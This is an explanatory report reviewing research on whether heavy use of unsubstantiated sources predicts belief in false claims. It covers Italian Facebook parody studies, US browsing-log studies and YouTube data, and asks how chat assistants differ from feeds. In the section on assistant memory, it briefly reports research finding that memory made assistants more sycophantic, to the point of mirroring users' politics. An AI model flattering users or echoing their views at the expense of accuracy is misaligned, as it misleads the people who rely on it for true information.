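# Selective exposure to unsubstantiated sources and belief in false claims, from social media feeds to AI chat assistants

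## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly by letting people pick articles in a laboratory. Once Facebook began recording what millions of people read and liked, researchers could ask whether people who consume a lot of poorly supported material also accept more claims that are plainly false. Mocanu, Rossi and colleagues (2014) reported in *Collective attention in the age of (mis)information* that they do, based on which Italian Facebook users liked a set of invented stories.

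The general claim under test is that a person's exposure to unsubstantiated sources predicts which false claims that person will accept. The evidence for it came from social media feeds. Many people now take their questions to a chat assistant, a general-purpose conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, which writes an answer, whereas a feed passes on other people's posts. The pattern found in feeds may not hold for chat assistants.

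An unsubstantiated source is a page, site or channel that regularly publishes claims without supporting evidence, whether or not each claim is false. The pages Mocanu and colleagues had in mind covered chemtrails, vaccines and autism, secret banking plots and a good deal of ordinary anger at politicians. In *Misinformation spreading on Facebook*, Zollo and Quattrociocchi (2017) say they sorted pages by whether a reader could verify the content, not by whether it was true. This keeps the claim that links following such pages to believing false things from being circular, because a page can print a true story about a corrupt minister without evidence, and following that page doesn't by itself mean believing something false.

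A source diet is the mix of sources a person habitually uses, which researchers measure from likes, browsing records or survey answers. The Facebook studies usually describe users as polarised when at least 95% of their likes go to one category of page. The formula in Zollo and Quattrociocchi is a little stricter. It subtracts likes on science posts from likes on conspiracy posts and divides the result by the total number of likes. The threshold is 0.95, which a user reaches with 39 conspiracy likes out of 40.

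In this report, "uptake" means accepting a false claim. Studies measure it by likes, shares, ratings of trust or stated beliefs, which do not all mean the same thing. Mocanu and colleagues counted likes and ignored comments, because a comment may be hostile. But a like is also weak evidence of belief, since people like posts that amuse them.

### Selective exposure and confirmation bias

Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, reportedly wanted his hotel room television tuned to a conservative news channel before he arrived. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) uses this as an everyday example of selective exposure, then pools decades of studies to measure its strength. In the typical experiment, participants state a view and then choose from a list of titles or abstracts, half supporting the view and half contradicting it. The pooled studies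 showed a moderate preference for supporting items (a standardised difference of 0.36), which *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts to about 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. At that ratio, the preference is far from total, since about a third of the items people chose contradicted their view.

The preference for supportive information also varies with circumstances. It is stronger when the view touches a person's values or is held with conviction, and weaker when the person has just read something supportive. It can even reverse when people expect to debate an issue, because they will need to know the other side's arguments. This matters for AI assistants because people often open them with a task in mind.

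Hart and colleagues also recall a distinction from a 1965 review by Freedman and Sears between choosing agreeable information and "de facto" selective exposure. In the de facto case, people outside the laboratory may meet mostly agreeable information simply because it predominates where they live and work. A one-sided set of sources therefore does not prove that anyone chose it. This could easily happen in a feed automatically filled with posts from a user's friends.

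Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief, usually without noticing. Selective exposure is the seeking part of this bias, which also affects how people interpret and remember evidence they have already encountered. For example, someone convinced that an aching knee forecasts rain remembers the aches that came before a wet day and forgets the ones that came before a dry one.

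People show the bias even when they have nothing at stake. Nickerson describes a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets and hearing whether each one fits. Many guess "successive even numbers" and propose only triplets that follow that rule. If the real rule is "any three numbers of increasing size", every triplet they propose will fit, and they can continue indefinitely without finding out that they are wrong. A person who asks an assistant for the evidence that vaccines cause autism is testing the claim in much the same way, and may not realize that the question favors one answer.

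### Three readings of "predicts"

The sources a person uses can predict what they will believe, even if those sources have no influence on their beliefs. In PsyPost's *New research upends the conventional wisdom about social media's influence* (2023), the political scientist Joseph Uscinski points out that most studies linking social media to conspiracy beliefs are observational, so they cannot show whether the media use produced the beliefs, believers went online to find ideas they already agreed with, or neither caused the other. The claim under test can be read in three ways, one for each of these possibilities.

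On the *marker reading*, the diet identifies people who were already susceptible. They hold certain beliefs and choose sources to match, so their choices indicate their susceptibility. On the *exposure reading*, the diet makes people susceptible, because months of unsupported claims make them less resistant to the next one. On the *trait reading*, some other characteristic causes both the diet and the acceptance of such claims.

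The leading candidate for that characteristic is conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) measure it with five statements that name no particular plot, such as that "secret organizations" greatly influence political decisions. Respondents rate how likely each statement is to be true, from 0 to 100%. Scores predicted belief in specific theories better than other personality and attitude measures did. Bruder and colleagues also cite the finding that people who think Princess Diana faked her death are more likely to think that someone murdered her. No coherent source could have persuaded them of both, so a general disposition seems a plausible explanation.

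Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Cause and effect*, compare the exposure and trait explanations as two models. In Model A, exposure to conspiracy theories leads to belief, and belief leads to behaviour such as refusing a vaccine. In Model B, predispositions and identities shape exposure, belief and behaviour. Taking vaccine conspiracy theories offline should reduce vaccine hesitancy if Model A is right, but should do very little if Model B is right. Uscinski and colleagues favour Model B, though they allow that Model A may hold in some cases. Their main criticism is that researchers have drawn causal conclusions from one-off surveys that cannot support them. A later literature review, *Belief in False Information* (2026), found no definitive results showing that using social media makes people believe false information, although four studies linked getting *news* there to such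 belief.

Comparing heavy and light users of social media who have equal conspiracy mentality would tell the readings apart. If the trait alone explained the link between social media use and belief, both groups should believe equally many conspiracy theories. *The Relationship Between Social Media Use and Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories* (Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this test with two American surveys from 2020, of 2,023 and 1,040 people. Among respondents lowest in conspiracy mentality, which the paper calls conspiracy thinking, social media use had no relationship with the number of conspiracy theories a person believed. The relationship appeared and grew stronger at higher levels of conspiracy mentality.

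This result is mixed, though it is often taken as support for the trait reading. If a common cause fully explained the relationship, the relationship would have flattened at every level of conspiracy mentality, but it flattened only at the lowest levels. The pattern is equally consistent with exposure affecting only people already inclined toward conspiracy theories and with those people using social media to look for such material. The conspiracy mentality score also correlated at 0.71 with the number of conspiracy theories believed, and one item on the scale is the claim that secret plots control much of our lives. Because the measure resembles the beliefs it is meant to explain, it cannot cleanly separate a prior disposition from beliefs a person already holds.

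A woman might read chemtrail pages on Facebook for five years and then start asking an AI assistant her questions. If the exposure explanation is right, her susceptibility to false claims depends on what she continues to read. An assistant that answers accurately should gradually reduce her susceptibility somewhat, while one that makes unsupported claims could make a newcomer susceptible in the same way the pages did.

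If the marker reading is right, she brings her beliefs with her. Her old likes still predict which claims she will accept, at least on subjects she already has views about, and giving her better information changes little until something changes her mind.

Under the trait reading, her likes matter only because they indicate her conspiracy mentality. Five questionnaire items that measure this mentality might predict her behaviour better than five years of Facebook records. They would also identify her neighbour, who has the same outlook but has never followed a conspiracy page. The trait could affect any of her interactions with the assistant, including by making her refuse to believe its corrections.

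### Encounter and acceptance

Nobody can accept a claim they have never met. For any group and any false claim, then:

**uptake rate = encounter rate × acceptance rate**

The encounter rate is the share of the group that encounters the claim, and the acceptance rate is the share of those people who then accept it. Studies that measure only the product of the two rates cannot show which rate is responsible for a difference between groups.

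Suppose that 1,000 people follow conspiracy pages and another 1,000 do not. The numbers below are invented.

| Where the claim circulates | Group | Encounter rate | Acceptance rate | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Followers | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Feed | Non-followers | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Assistant | Followers | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Assistant | Non-followers | 30% | 20% | 6% |

On the feed, followers supply 120 of the 140 believers because they saw the claim six times as often as non-followers, though both groups are equally gullible. A researcher who looked only at believers might wrongly conclude that followers are six times as gullible. If both groups instead used an assistant that mentioned the claim to 30% of each, they would believe it at the same rate. But if followers accepted the claim 40% of the time and non-followers 10%, 12% of followers and 3% of non-followers would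 believe it after using the same assistant, so a gap would remain.

Group size can mislead in a similar way. If there were 3,000 followers and 1,000 non-followers, and 5% of each accepted the claim, followers would make up three quarters of the believers even though both groups behaved the same way. A group's share of the believers is therefore meaningful only when compared with its base rate, which is its share of the whole population studied.

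Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) applied the same multiplication to Twitter in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*. For each of 139 popular news articles, they estimated how many users in each ideological group could have seen it. They multiplied that number by the share of survey respondents with the same ideology who judged the article true, then added up the results across groups. For the 37 articles that fact-checkers rated false or misleading, they estimated about 16.5 million potential exposures. In about 5.8 million of these, the user was likely to believe the article, an acceptance rate of roughly 35%.

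Both factors are rough estimates. Tokita and colleagues assumed that everyone who followed a sharer saw the article, which gives an upper bound on exposure. Their acceptance figures come from survey respondents who were asked to read the article, and they modeled belief as depending only on ideology.

The identity is true by definition, but its two factors can affect each other. *Belief in False Information* lists repetition among the things associated with believing falsehoods, so a group that sees a claim ten times may accept it more readily than a group that sees it once. People who look for a claim are also probably more willing to believe it than people who come across it by chance. A change in how claims reach people can therefore change the acceptance rate even if nobody's character has changed.

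### How feeds and assistants deliver a claim

A feed selects from posts that already exist. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook first gathers the posts shared by a user's friends, followed pages and groups, leaving out those flagged for breaking its rules. It then uses signals to predict which posts the user will find most valuable, and ranks them. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, based on what the user has recently followed, liked or engaged with. A like is therefore a measure of what the user consumes and also influences what the user is shown next.

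X similarly mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the ranking model, which orders posts by the engagement it predicts, now uses the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann judges the published code less transparent than it first appears; earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. Even so, the model only chooses among posts written by others, and each post appears under its author's name.

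An assistant writes its own text. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that produces an answer piece by piece. The model is then trained further, partly on people's ratings of answers, to respond helpfully. If web search is on, the assistant can also look up pages and use their contents in its reply, often with links. The model receives the conversation so far along with each new message, so the wording of a question, including any false premise, is part of the input it uses to produce the answer.

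Many assistants also keep a memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that the system can use in later ones. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking. Assistants can use memory, the current conversation and the user's stated preferences to adapt their answers to the user, which is called personalisation. CJR cites research in which memory made assistants more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, sometimes to the point of mirroring the user's politics. CJR also noted that, as of April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalisation changes the news and news sources an assistant presents.

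On both social media feeds and AI chat assistants, a false claim passes through four steps before a person believes it. The first is *choice of source*, such as following a page or choosing Grok over ChatGPT. The second is *asking or looking*, which means typing a question in particular words or scrolling a feed. The third is *supply*, which is what the system sends back. Researchers often study supply through audits, in which they pose as users, send set questions and score the answers. The fourth is *acceptance*, which is whether the person believes the claim. The first three steps together determine the encounter rate, and a person's habits can influence any of them.

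"Encounter" needs a more careful definition when the source is an assistant. On a feed, the claim usually comes from someone else, but in a conversation with an assistant, the user may bring it up to ask whether it is true. The claim then appears on the screen whatever the assistant says, so a useful count of encounters has to record whether the assistant endorsed it, hedged, or said it was false.

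## Facebook records behind the original claim

The Facebook evidence comes mainly from one research group around Walter Quattrociocchi of the IMT school in Lucca, Italy. Their papers use nearly the same method. They downloaded the public likes and comments on a set of Facebook pages, grouped users by the kind of page they liked, and counted how many in each group also liked made-up posts from a parody page. Parodies suit this purpose because nobody disputes that they are false.

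### The senator who did not exist

Mocanu and colleagues collected six months of activity on 50 Facebook pages, from September 2012 to February 2013, when Italy was preparing for a general election. Eight of the pages belonged to mainstream newspapers, 26 were "alternative" pages that published poorly supported claims, and 16 were devoted to political activism. About 2.37 million people used these pages and gave 23 million likes.

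To label a user, the researchers calculated the percentage of that person's likes that went to each class, with a 95% confidence interval around each percentage because a few likes are a small sample of someone's tastes. They labelled the user only if the interval for the favourite class did not overlap the other two. Someone with ten likes, all for one political movement, counts as an activist, while someone who splits ten likes six to four gets no label. The rule was designed to exclude people with mixed tastes, and there were many. A third of the people active on alternative pages were also active on the activist ones.

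Mocanu and colleagues do not give the formula for the interval, and the choice matters a great deal for people with few likes. An exact binomial interval would require at least six likes, all in the same class. The simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, so a single like would be enough.

The false posts came from one parody page, *Semplicemente me*, which had published 2,788 of them. The best known announced that the Italian Senate had passed a bill by a Senator Cirenga, with 257 votes in favour and 165 abstentions. The bill supposedly set aside 134 billion euros, about a tenth of Italy's GDP, to help politicians find jobs if they lost the election. Neither the senator nor the bill existed. As the news site Blitz Quotidiano pointed out, the Senate then had 315 elected members plus a few senators for life, too few for the 422 votes and abstentions reported.

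Users shared the post about 35,000 times in under a month. A page devoted to political debate reposted the picture with its own commentary, and protesters in several Italian cities later cited the law as a grievance. Bessi, Scala and colleagues (2014) tracked the reaction day by day in *The economy of attention in the age of (mis)information*. Political activists and users of alternative news gave the post its early attention, and the latter left the most comments. The protests show that some people believed the law was real, and they are the clearest evidence in these papers that a parody fooled anyone.

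Mocanu and colleagues could label 1,279 of the people who liked at least one of the 2,788 posts. Users of alternative news made up 56% of those labeled, and the other two groups made up 26% and 18%. The researchers concluded that people who prefer alternative sources, perhaps because they want to escape manipulation by the mainstream media, are more susceptible to false information.

### Conspiracy readers and science readers

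Bessi, Coletto and colleagues (2015), in *Science vs Conspiracy*, repeated the exercise with a longer record and a sharper contrast between types of page. They downloaded four years of posts, from 2010 to 2014, from 39 Italian conspiracy pages and 34 science pages, with 9.2 million likes from about 1.2 million people. This time they labelled users by the 95% threshold alone, and found 790,899 polarised towards conspiracy pages and 255,225 towards science pages.

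The false material was 4,709 posts from *Semplicemente me* and a second parody page, *Simply Humans*, which specialised in mocking conspiracy theories. One post claimed that chemtrails contain the active ingredient of Viagra. Another announced a new lamp made of plutonium and uranium that would solve the world's energy problems.

The published paper's abstract says that conspiracy users gave 77.92% of likes and 80.86% of comments, but its body gives 80.86% for likes and 77.92% for comments. The preprint that Bessi, Coletto and colleagues (2014) had posted under almost the same title has the same figures as the body.

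The percentages as given in the body of the paper are more likely to be right, because they match whole numbers of users. The paper reports that 3,888 labelled users liked a parody post and 3,959 commented on one. Conspiracy users would make up 80.86% of the first group if there were 3,144 of them, and 77.92% of the second if there were 3,085. If the two percentages are swapped, no whole number of users produces either one. The match also suggests that the percentages are shares of users, though the paper refers to "likes" and "comments".

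### Correcting for group size

Conspiracy users made up four fifths of the parody likers, but they were already 75.6% of all the polarised users in the data. They would have supplied about three quarters of the parody likers even if both groups had been equally likely to like parody. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that the conspiracy pages had attracted three times more users, but they did not adjust the four-fifths figure for that difference.

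The table below does so. It is this report's own calculation from the published counts.

| | Conspiracy users | Science users | Conspiracy rate ÷ science rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All polarised users | 790,899 | 255,225 | |
| Liked a parody post | 3,144 (0.40%) | 744 (0.29%) | 1.36 |
| Commented on a parody post | 3,085 (0.39%) | 874 (0.34%) | 1.14 |

Conspiracy users were therefore about 1.36 times as likely as science users to like a parody and 1.14 times as likely to comment on one. The 95% interval for the first ratio runs from about 1.26 to 1.48, so chance alone does not explain the difference in likes. Still, the difference between the groups is far smaller than a split of 81 to 19 suggests.

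The difference in comments is weaker still. Conspiracy users generally wrote about 1.5 times as many comments as science users, averaging about 0.82 per person on the 73 pages against 0.55. Compared with how much they usually wrote, they commented, if anything, slightly less on the parody pages.

These ratios rest on the assumptions that the percentages are shares of people, that everyone the researchers labelled could have come across the parodies, and that privacy settings hid the two groups' activity equally. Most importantly, the ratios compare uptake, not acceptance among people who saw the posts, because nobody recorded who saw them.

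If conspiracy users were twice as likely as science users to see the parodies, the ratio of their acceptance rates would be 1.36 ÷ 2, or 0.68, meaning science users were more willing to like the ones they saw. An exposure ratio of 1.36 would account for the whole difference, and a higher ratio would more than account for it.

*Viral Misinformation* (Anagnostopoulos, Del Vicario and colleagues, 2014) used the same Italian data and provides some evidence on whether that much extra exposure is plausible. The parody pages had only about 7,000 and 1,000 followers, yet one post passed 100,000 shares, so most people who saw the popular posts must have seen them through someone's share. Sharing was much more common around conspiracy pages, where posts drew about 2.5 shares for every like, compared with 0.6 on science pages. The friends of polarised users also tended to have the same label, and this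 tendency was stronger for more active users. A parody that entered this network would probably have reached conspiracy users more often.

There is also reason to suspect the opposite, because Anagnostopoulos and colleagues thank both parody pages, alongside debunking groups, for helping to compile the list of sources. The people running the pages evidently had ties to sceptics, and some of their regular audience may have been science readers who enjoyed the joke. In that case, science users could have seen the posts more often than expected from their numbers, and many of their likes would have expressed amusement. The gap in *belief* would then be larger than 1.36. Choosing between these two accounts would require a record of who saw which posts.

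The 2014 study lacks the data for the same correction. Mocanu and colleagues report how many people used each class of page but not how many received each label, and the follow-up paper on the Senate post doesn't report this either. Users of alternative pages made up 34% of the summed users of all three classes, a total that counts people twice if they used two. As a rough guess, if the labels followed the same proportions, users of alternative news were about 2.5 times as likely as the rest to like a parody. But if users of alternative news made up 56% of the labelled users, they were exactly as likely as the rest to do so. The earlier study might therefore contain a stronger effect than the later one, or none at all.

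### Exposure as a proxy for gullibility

Later papers from the group describe these results more boldly. *Debunking in a world of tribes* (Zollo, Bessi and colleagues, 2017) cites the earlier Facebook studies to support the claim that continued exposure to unsubstantiated rumors "may be a good proxy to detect gullibility", meaning acceptance of highly implausible theories.

In the Italian data, about one in 269 polarised users liked a parody post, compared with one in 252 conspiracy users. Being a conspiracy user is therefore a poor proxy for liking parodies, barely better than being any polarised user, and more than 99% of the people it picked out would not have liked one. The rates are low partly because most users probably never saw any of the posts. A test in which everyone read the same parodies might separate the groups better, but the Facebook records did not include one.

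The same paper, however, concludes that the main problem behind misinformation is "conservatism rather than gullibility", meaning that people hold on to what they already think. This explanation fits the results better. A person who likes a fake story about chemtrails because it agrees with fifty others on the subject is being consistent, and may be no easier to fool about anything else.

### What a like on a parody can mean

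Bessi and colleagues concede that they could not detect ironic likes, an awkward limitation when the material consists of jokes. According to the paper, the Senate post even included a notice that it was satirical. Some angry Italians missed the notice, and others may have liked the post because it expressed what they felt about politicians.

Comments don't reliably show belief either. In the same data, science users left 13,603 comments on conspiracy pages, nearly a tenth of their total, while conspiracy users left only 5,954 on science pages. The researchers suggest that science users were trying to stop conspiracy stories from spreading. Their comments under a parody could likewise have been laughter, or corrections to someone who had taken it seriously.

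Zollo and Quattrociocchi answer with Poe's law, an internet adage that any parody of an extreme view, however absurd, will be mistaken by someone for the real thing unless it is obviously humorous. They think that a false post becomes credible to conspiracy users because it fits the story they already accept. That is a reasonable account of the Senate law, but it also implies that the parodies were not a neutral test, because they imitated the pages that one of the two groups followed.

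Anagnostopoulos and colleagues show how much the subject of a post mattered. The most popular parody, with 132,000 shares, was about the calendar rather than a conspiracy. It said that October 2013 would have five Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays for the first time in 5,467 years, and that the Chinese had a name for such a year. The month did have five of each, but this happens about every seven years, and the Chinese phrase is meaningless. The next two most popular were the Senate law and a story about money paid to a former speaker of the lower house. Conspiracy users outnumbered science users by between four and ten to one on these three posts. The ratio was about three to one in the data as a whole, so conspiracy users appeared on these posts at somewhere between 1.3 and 3.2 times the rate of science users.

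Science users gave almost no likes to the two most popular posts that directly imitated conspiracy theories, the uranium lamp and the Viagra in the chemtrails. The gap between science and conspiracy users therefore widens as the parody comes closer to what conspiracy users normally read. A fair comparison would also have needed false posts that imitated science pages, such as an invented discovery at CERN with a plausible photograph. Science users might have liked many of these. The experiment shows selective exposure to false material, in that people like false posts of the kind they already follow, but it cannot show that one group is more credulous in general.

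*Viral Misinformation* also treats polarisation as a driver of virality. For each parody post, it calculates what fraction of each liker's likes had gone to conspiracy pages, then averages those fractions. Among posts shared more than 100 times, the average settles at about 0.76. Users drawn at random from the data would have had nearly the same average, because 75.6% of the polarised users were conspiracy users, yet the paper calls the figure high. For the most viral posts, the average peaks at around 0.8, only slightly higher.

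### One like is enough

The 95% threshold is strict for heavy users but lax for light ones. A user with up to 20 likes counts as polarised only if every like falls on the same side, which happens very easily with one or two likes. For example, someone who liked one conspiracy post in four years, and no science post, counts as polarised because 100% of their likes went to conspiracy pages.

Light users were common. The people who liked conspiracy posts gave 7.7 likes each on average, and a few very active users pulled that average up. Many of the 790,899 "conspiracy users" must have been people who once liked an appealing picture. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 50% to 99%, but changing the percentage doesn't filter out people who gave a single like, as a minimum number of likes would. They also caution that their "conspiracy users" do not necessarily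 believe in conspiracy theories, which others tend to leave out when they cite the results.

Labels that include so many casual users probably reduce the measured difference. If committed readers respond more to false posts, mixing them with people who liked one post would pull the group's average down towards everyone else's. The researchers avoid this problem in their best evidence, which is based on how committed each person was.

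In *Social determinants of content selection in the age of (mis)information*, Bessi, Caldarelli and colleagues (2014) ranked polarised users by engagement, measured by the number of likes a person had given within their preferred category. Among conspiracy users, likes on parody posts rose with engagement, but comments did not show the same tendency. They interpret this as a sign of high credulity among people who avoid scrutiny of their beliefs. *Science vs Conspiracy* similarly appeals to a "need for cognitive closure", the wish to settle on an answer and stop examining it, which psychologists had linked to conspiracy beliefs. Neither paper measured that trait in its users.

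A gradient like this is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of two groups. If exposure to unsubstantiated content makes people more accepting of false claims, more exposure should go with more acceptance, and it did. But a person who has liked 450 conspiracy posts also spends a lot of time on Facebook, sees more of what circulates there and likes posts habitually. All three would raise the number of parody likes without any change in credulity. Separating these effects from credulity would require comparing the fraction of parodies each person liked, out of those they *saw*, with the same fraction for harmless posts, but Facebook's public records did not contain views.

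These comparisons leave out most of the people who liked the parodies. *Social determinants* counts 16,833 of them (a later chapter by Zollo and Quattrociocchi has 15,209), but only 3,888 had a label. The other three quarters had either liked nothing on the 73 pages or liked both kinds. They may have been ordinary users who found the posts funny or plausible. The statement that conspiracy users were the main audience for false posts applies only to the quarter whom the researchers could classify.

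### Whether debunking keeps people on conspiracy pages

The group also claimed that conspiracy users who encountered corrections kept using conspiracy pages for longer, which would mean that fact-checkers were making matters worse.

*Social determinants* introduced the idea using 4,502 posts from six Italian debunking pages. It measured each conspiracy user's "lifetime", the time between their first and last like on conspiracy posts. It then used survival curves, which show the fraction of a group still active after a given time, to compare users who had commented on a debunking post with those who had not. The curves were almost the same at ten likes, but at 450 likes the users who had commented on debunking posts stayed active longer.

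Zollo and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, using data from 2010 to 2014 on 54 million American users, 330 conspiracy pages, 83 science pages and 50,220 posts from 66 debunking pages. They found that the debunking posts mostly reached people who did not need them. Science users gave 67% of the likes on these posts, and conspiracy users less than 7%. Of 9.8 million polarised conspiracy users, only 117,736, or 1.2%, had commented on a debunking post, which is how the paper defines contact.

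That last count, of 117,736 conspiracy users who each commented on a debunking post at least once, conflicts with another figure in the same paper. Conspiracy users wrote 3.88% of the 488,279 comments on debunking posts, or about 19,000, which is too few for each of those users to have written one. Perhaps the count of 117,736 includes people who only liked a debunking post, since conspiracy users gave about 270,000 likes there. Either way, the argument relies on the behaviour of a group that doesn't quite match the paper's description.

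For these users the researchers fitted a Cox model, a standard method that compares the rate at which two groups drop out over time:

**h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)**

Here h(t) is the chance that a user who is still active at time t stops then, h₀(t) is the same chance for a baseline user, and x indicates whether the user ever had contact with debunking. Users without contact were 1.76 times as likely as users with contact to stop commenting, and 2.07 times as likely to stop liking posts. Zollo and Quattrociocchi describe the wider result as a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken.

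The problem is that x has a single value for a user's whole history. Someone who followed conspiracy pages for three years and commented on a debunking post in the last month counts as "exposed" from the first day, but they had to still be active in the last month to make that comment. People who stopped after a week had almost no time to meet a debunking post, so nearly all of them end up in the unexposed group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. It makes a treatment seem to prolong life when patients must live long enough to receive it.

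An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 10,000 people start following conspiracy pages, and half lose interest after one month and half after twelve. Each person has a 2% chance of commenting on a debunking post in every month they remain, and commenting doesn't change how long they stay. About 100 of those who stay one month and 1,076 of those who stay twelve will comment. The commenters will have stayed for 11.1 months on average, and everyone else for 5.9. Comparing the two groups would make the corrections seem to have almost doubled people's time on the pages, even though they had no effect.

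The usual remedy is to let x change over time, counting a user as unexposed until the day of first contact and as exposed afterwards. The paper doesn't describe this step. The earlier Italian analysis compared users with similar numbers of likes, which removes some of the bias because people who stay longer usually give more likes. Some bias remains, because one user may have collected 450 likes over three months and another over three years.

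Another result in *Social determinants* makes the artefact explanation more likely. Contact with *parody* posts was associated with longer use, just as contact with debunking posts was. The researchers infer that both mockery and contradiction entrench people. But conspiracy users apparently took the parody posts for confirmation, so it would be odd if these had the same effect as posts telling them they were wrong. The two results would also look alike if neither kind of post had any effect and people who stayed longer simply saw more of everything.

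Zollo and colleagues have another argument that is less directly affected by the timing problem. They compared the same users before and after their first comment on a debunking post, and found that daily likes and comments on conspiracy posts went up. This is better because each person serves as their own comparison, but people choose when to comment. Someone who becomes absorbed in vaccines in March may argue with a debunking page in April and like even more vaccine posts in May, all because of the interest that began in March. A comparison with similar users who had grown more active at the same time, but had not seen a debunking post, would have helped rule this out. They also note that the people who commented on debunking posts were heavier commenters in general.

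The paper also reports that comments under debunking posts were mostly negative, even among science users, so the tone is poor evidence that corrections angered the people they contradicted. The software that classified the tone agreed with human readers about 65% of the time, and it did not distinguish anger at the debunker from anger at the hoax.

Experiments avoid these difficulties because the researcher decides who reads the correction. Zollo and Quattrociocchi cite a well-known experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which some corrections of political claims made people who held those claims believe them more firmly. Most later attempts to find this effect failed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. On average, people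 moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome to their political side.

Those experiments measured people's beliefs shortly after they read a correction, whereas the Facebook studies tracked how long people kept liking the same kind of page. A reader might accept that one vaccine story was false and still follow the page that published it. The experiments therefore do not directly contradict the finding that conspiracy users stayed, but they do remove its most natural explanation, that corrections harden belief. The timing problem could explain the finding without any change in belief.

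## Browsing records, panel surveys and field experiments

Nobody recorded who saw the Italian parody posts, and likes were almost the only evidence that anyone believed them. Later researchers, most of them in the United States, tried to measure both exposure and belief. Some put software on volunteers' computers to log the pages they opened. Others asked the same people about their beliefs months apart, and one large team worked with Meta to change what thousands of Facebook users saw. Their results confirm that people choose sources that suit them, but give much less support to the idea that those sources then make people believe false claims.

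### Visits to untrustworthy sites

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) followed 2,525 American adults who let the polling firm YouGov log their web traffic during the last weeks of the campaign. They counted visits to 490 sites that journalists, fact-checkers or trained raters had marked as untrustworthy. Fact-checkers had found more than 93% of the articles they examined from these sites to be false.

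About 44% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site, and these sites supplied about 6% of the news articles people read. Untrustworthy conservative sites made up 11.0% of Trump supporters' news reading but 0.8% of Clinton supporters'. Untrustworthy liberal sites made up 0.4% of Trump supporters' news reading and 1.1% of Clinton supporters'.

This is selective exposure in ordinary life, but it also depended heavily on which articles were available. Clinton supporters read about 1.4 articles from untrustworthy liberal sites for every one from untrustworthy conservative sites, a weaker preference than the roughly two to one that Hart and colleagues' pooled experiments imply. Trump supporters read about 27 of the conservative articles for every liberal one. If both groups favoured their own side equally, these figures would imply a preference of about six to one, with conservative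 articles about four and a half times as available as liberal ones. Equal preference is only an assumption, but without some allowance for supply, the figures would imply that selective exposure is enormous among Trump supporters and slight among Clinton supporters.

The browsing records also bear on the Italian results, where the gap in likes would disappear if conspiracy users were 1.36 times as likely as science users to see the parodies. In the American data, Trump supporters were about twice as likely as Clinton supporters to open at least one article from an untrustworthy conservative site (56.7% compared with 27.7%). Visits to websites in 2016 are not directly comparable to seeing parody posts in Italy, but a difference in exposure large enough to explain the Italian gap appears to be quite ordinary.

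Guess and colleagues did not measure belief, but they offer two indirect signs of it. People spent an average of 64 seconds on each untrustworthy article and 42 on each hard-news article, so they were not closing the untrustworthy pages right away. Trump supporters who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers got a smaller share of their news from these sites than those who got every question wrong. Neither finding shows that a reader accepted a particular claim.

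In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the 2016 analysis with 1,151 people and found that the audience had shrunk. Only 26.2% of Americans visited any untrustworthy site, even though the list of sites was more than three times as long. Facebook led to 15.1% of the visits in 2016 and 5.6% in 2020. The audience shrank mainly among people with liberal news diets. There was no clear decline among the tenth with the most conservative diets, about 85% of whom had visited such a site in 2016, so casual visitors seem to have stopped more readily than committed ones. Trump supporters were 1.6 times as likely as Clinton supporters to visit an untrustworthy site of any kind in 2016, and twice as likely as Biden supporters in 2020.

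### What people choose and what algorithms show them

A browsing log shows that someone opened a page, but not whether they sought it out or a platform showed it to them. To distinguish the two, researchers also need a record of what the platform showed the person.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses browsing records and survey answers collected from 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. A browser extension saved each YouTube page they visited, including the recommended videos beside the one playing. The researchers used expert lists to identify "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and "extremist" ones, such as those of white supremacists. The lists do not show whether a channel's claims are false. Joe Rogan's talk show accounted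 for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Most participants watched no alternative or extremist videos; 15% saw at least one alternative video and 6% saw at least one extremist video. People who already subscribed to a channel of the same type accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist views. About half of all these views began with a link from outside YouTube.

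Chen and colleagues then looked for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead someone to material they had not sought. They counted a case only if a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while not subscribed to any channel of that type. Just 3% of participants did so, and these cases made up 0.01% of all video visits.

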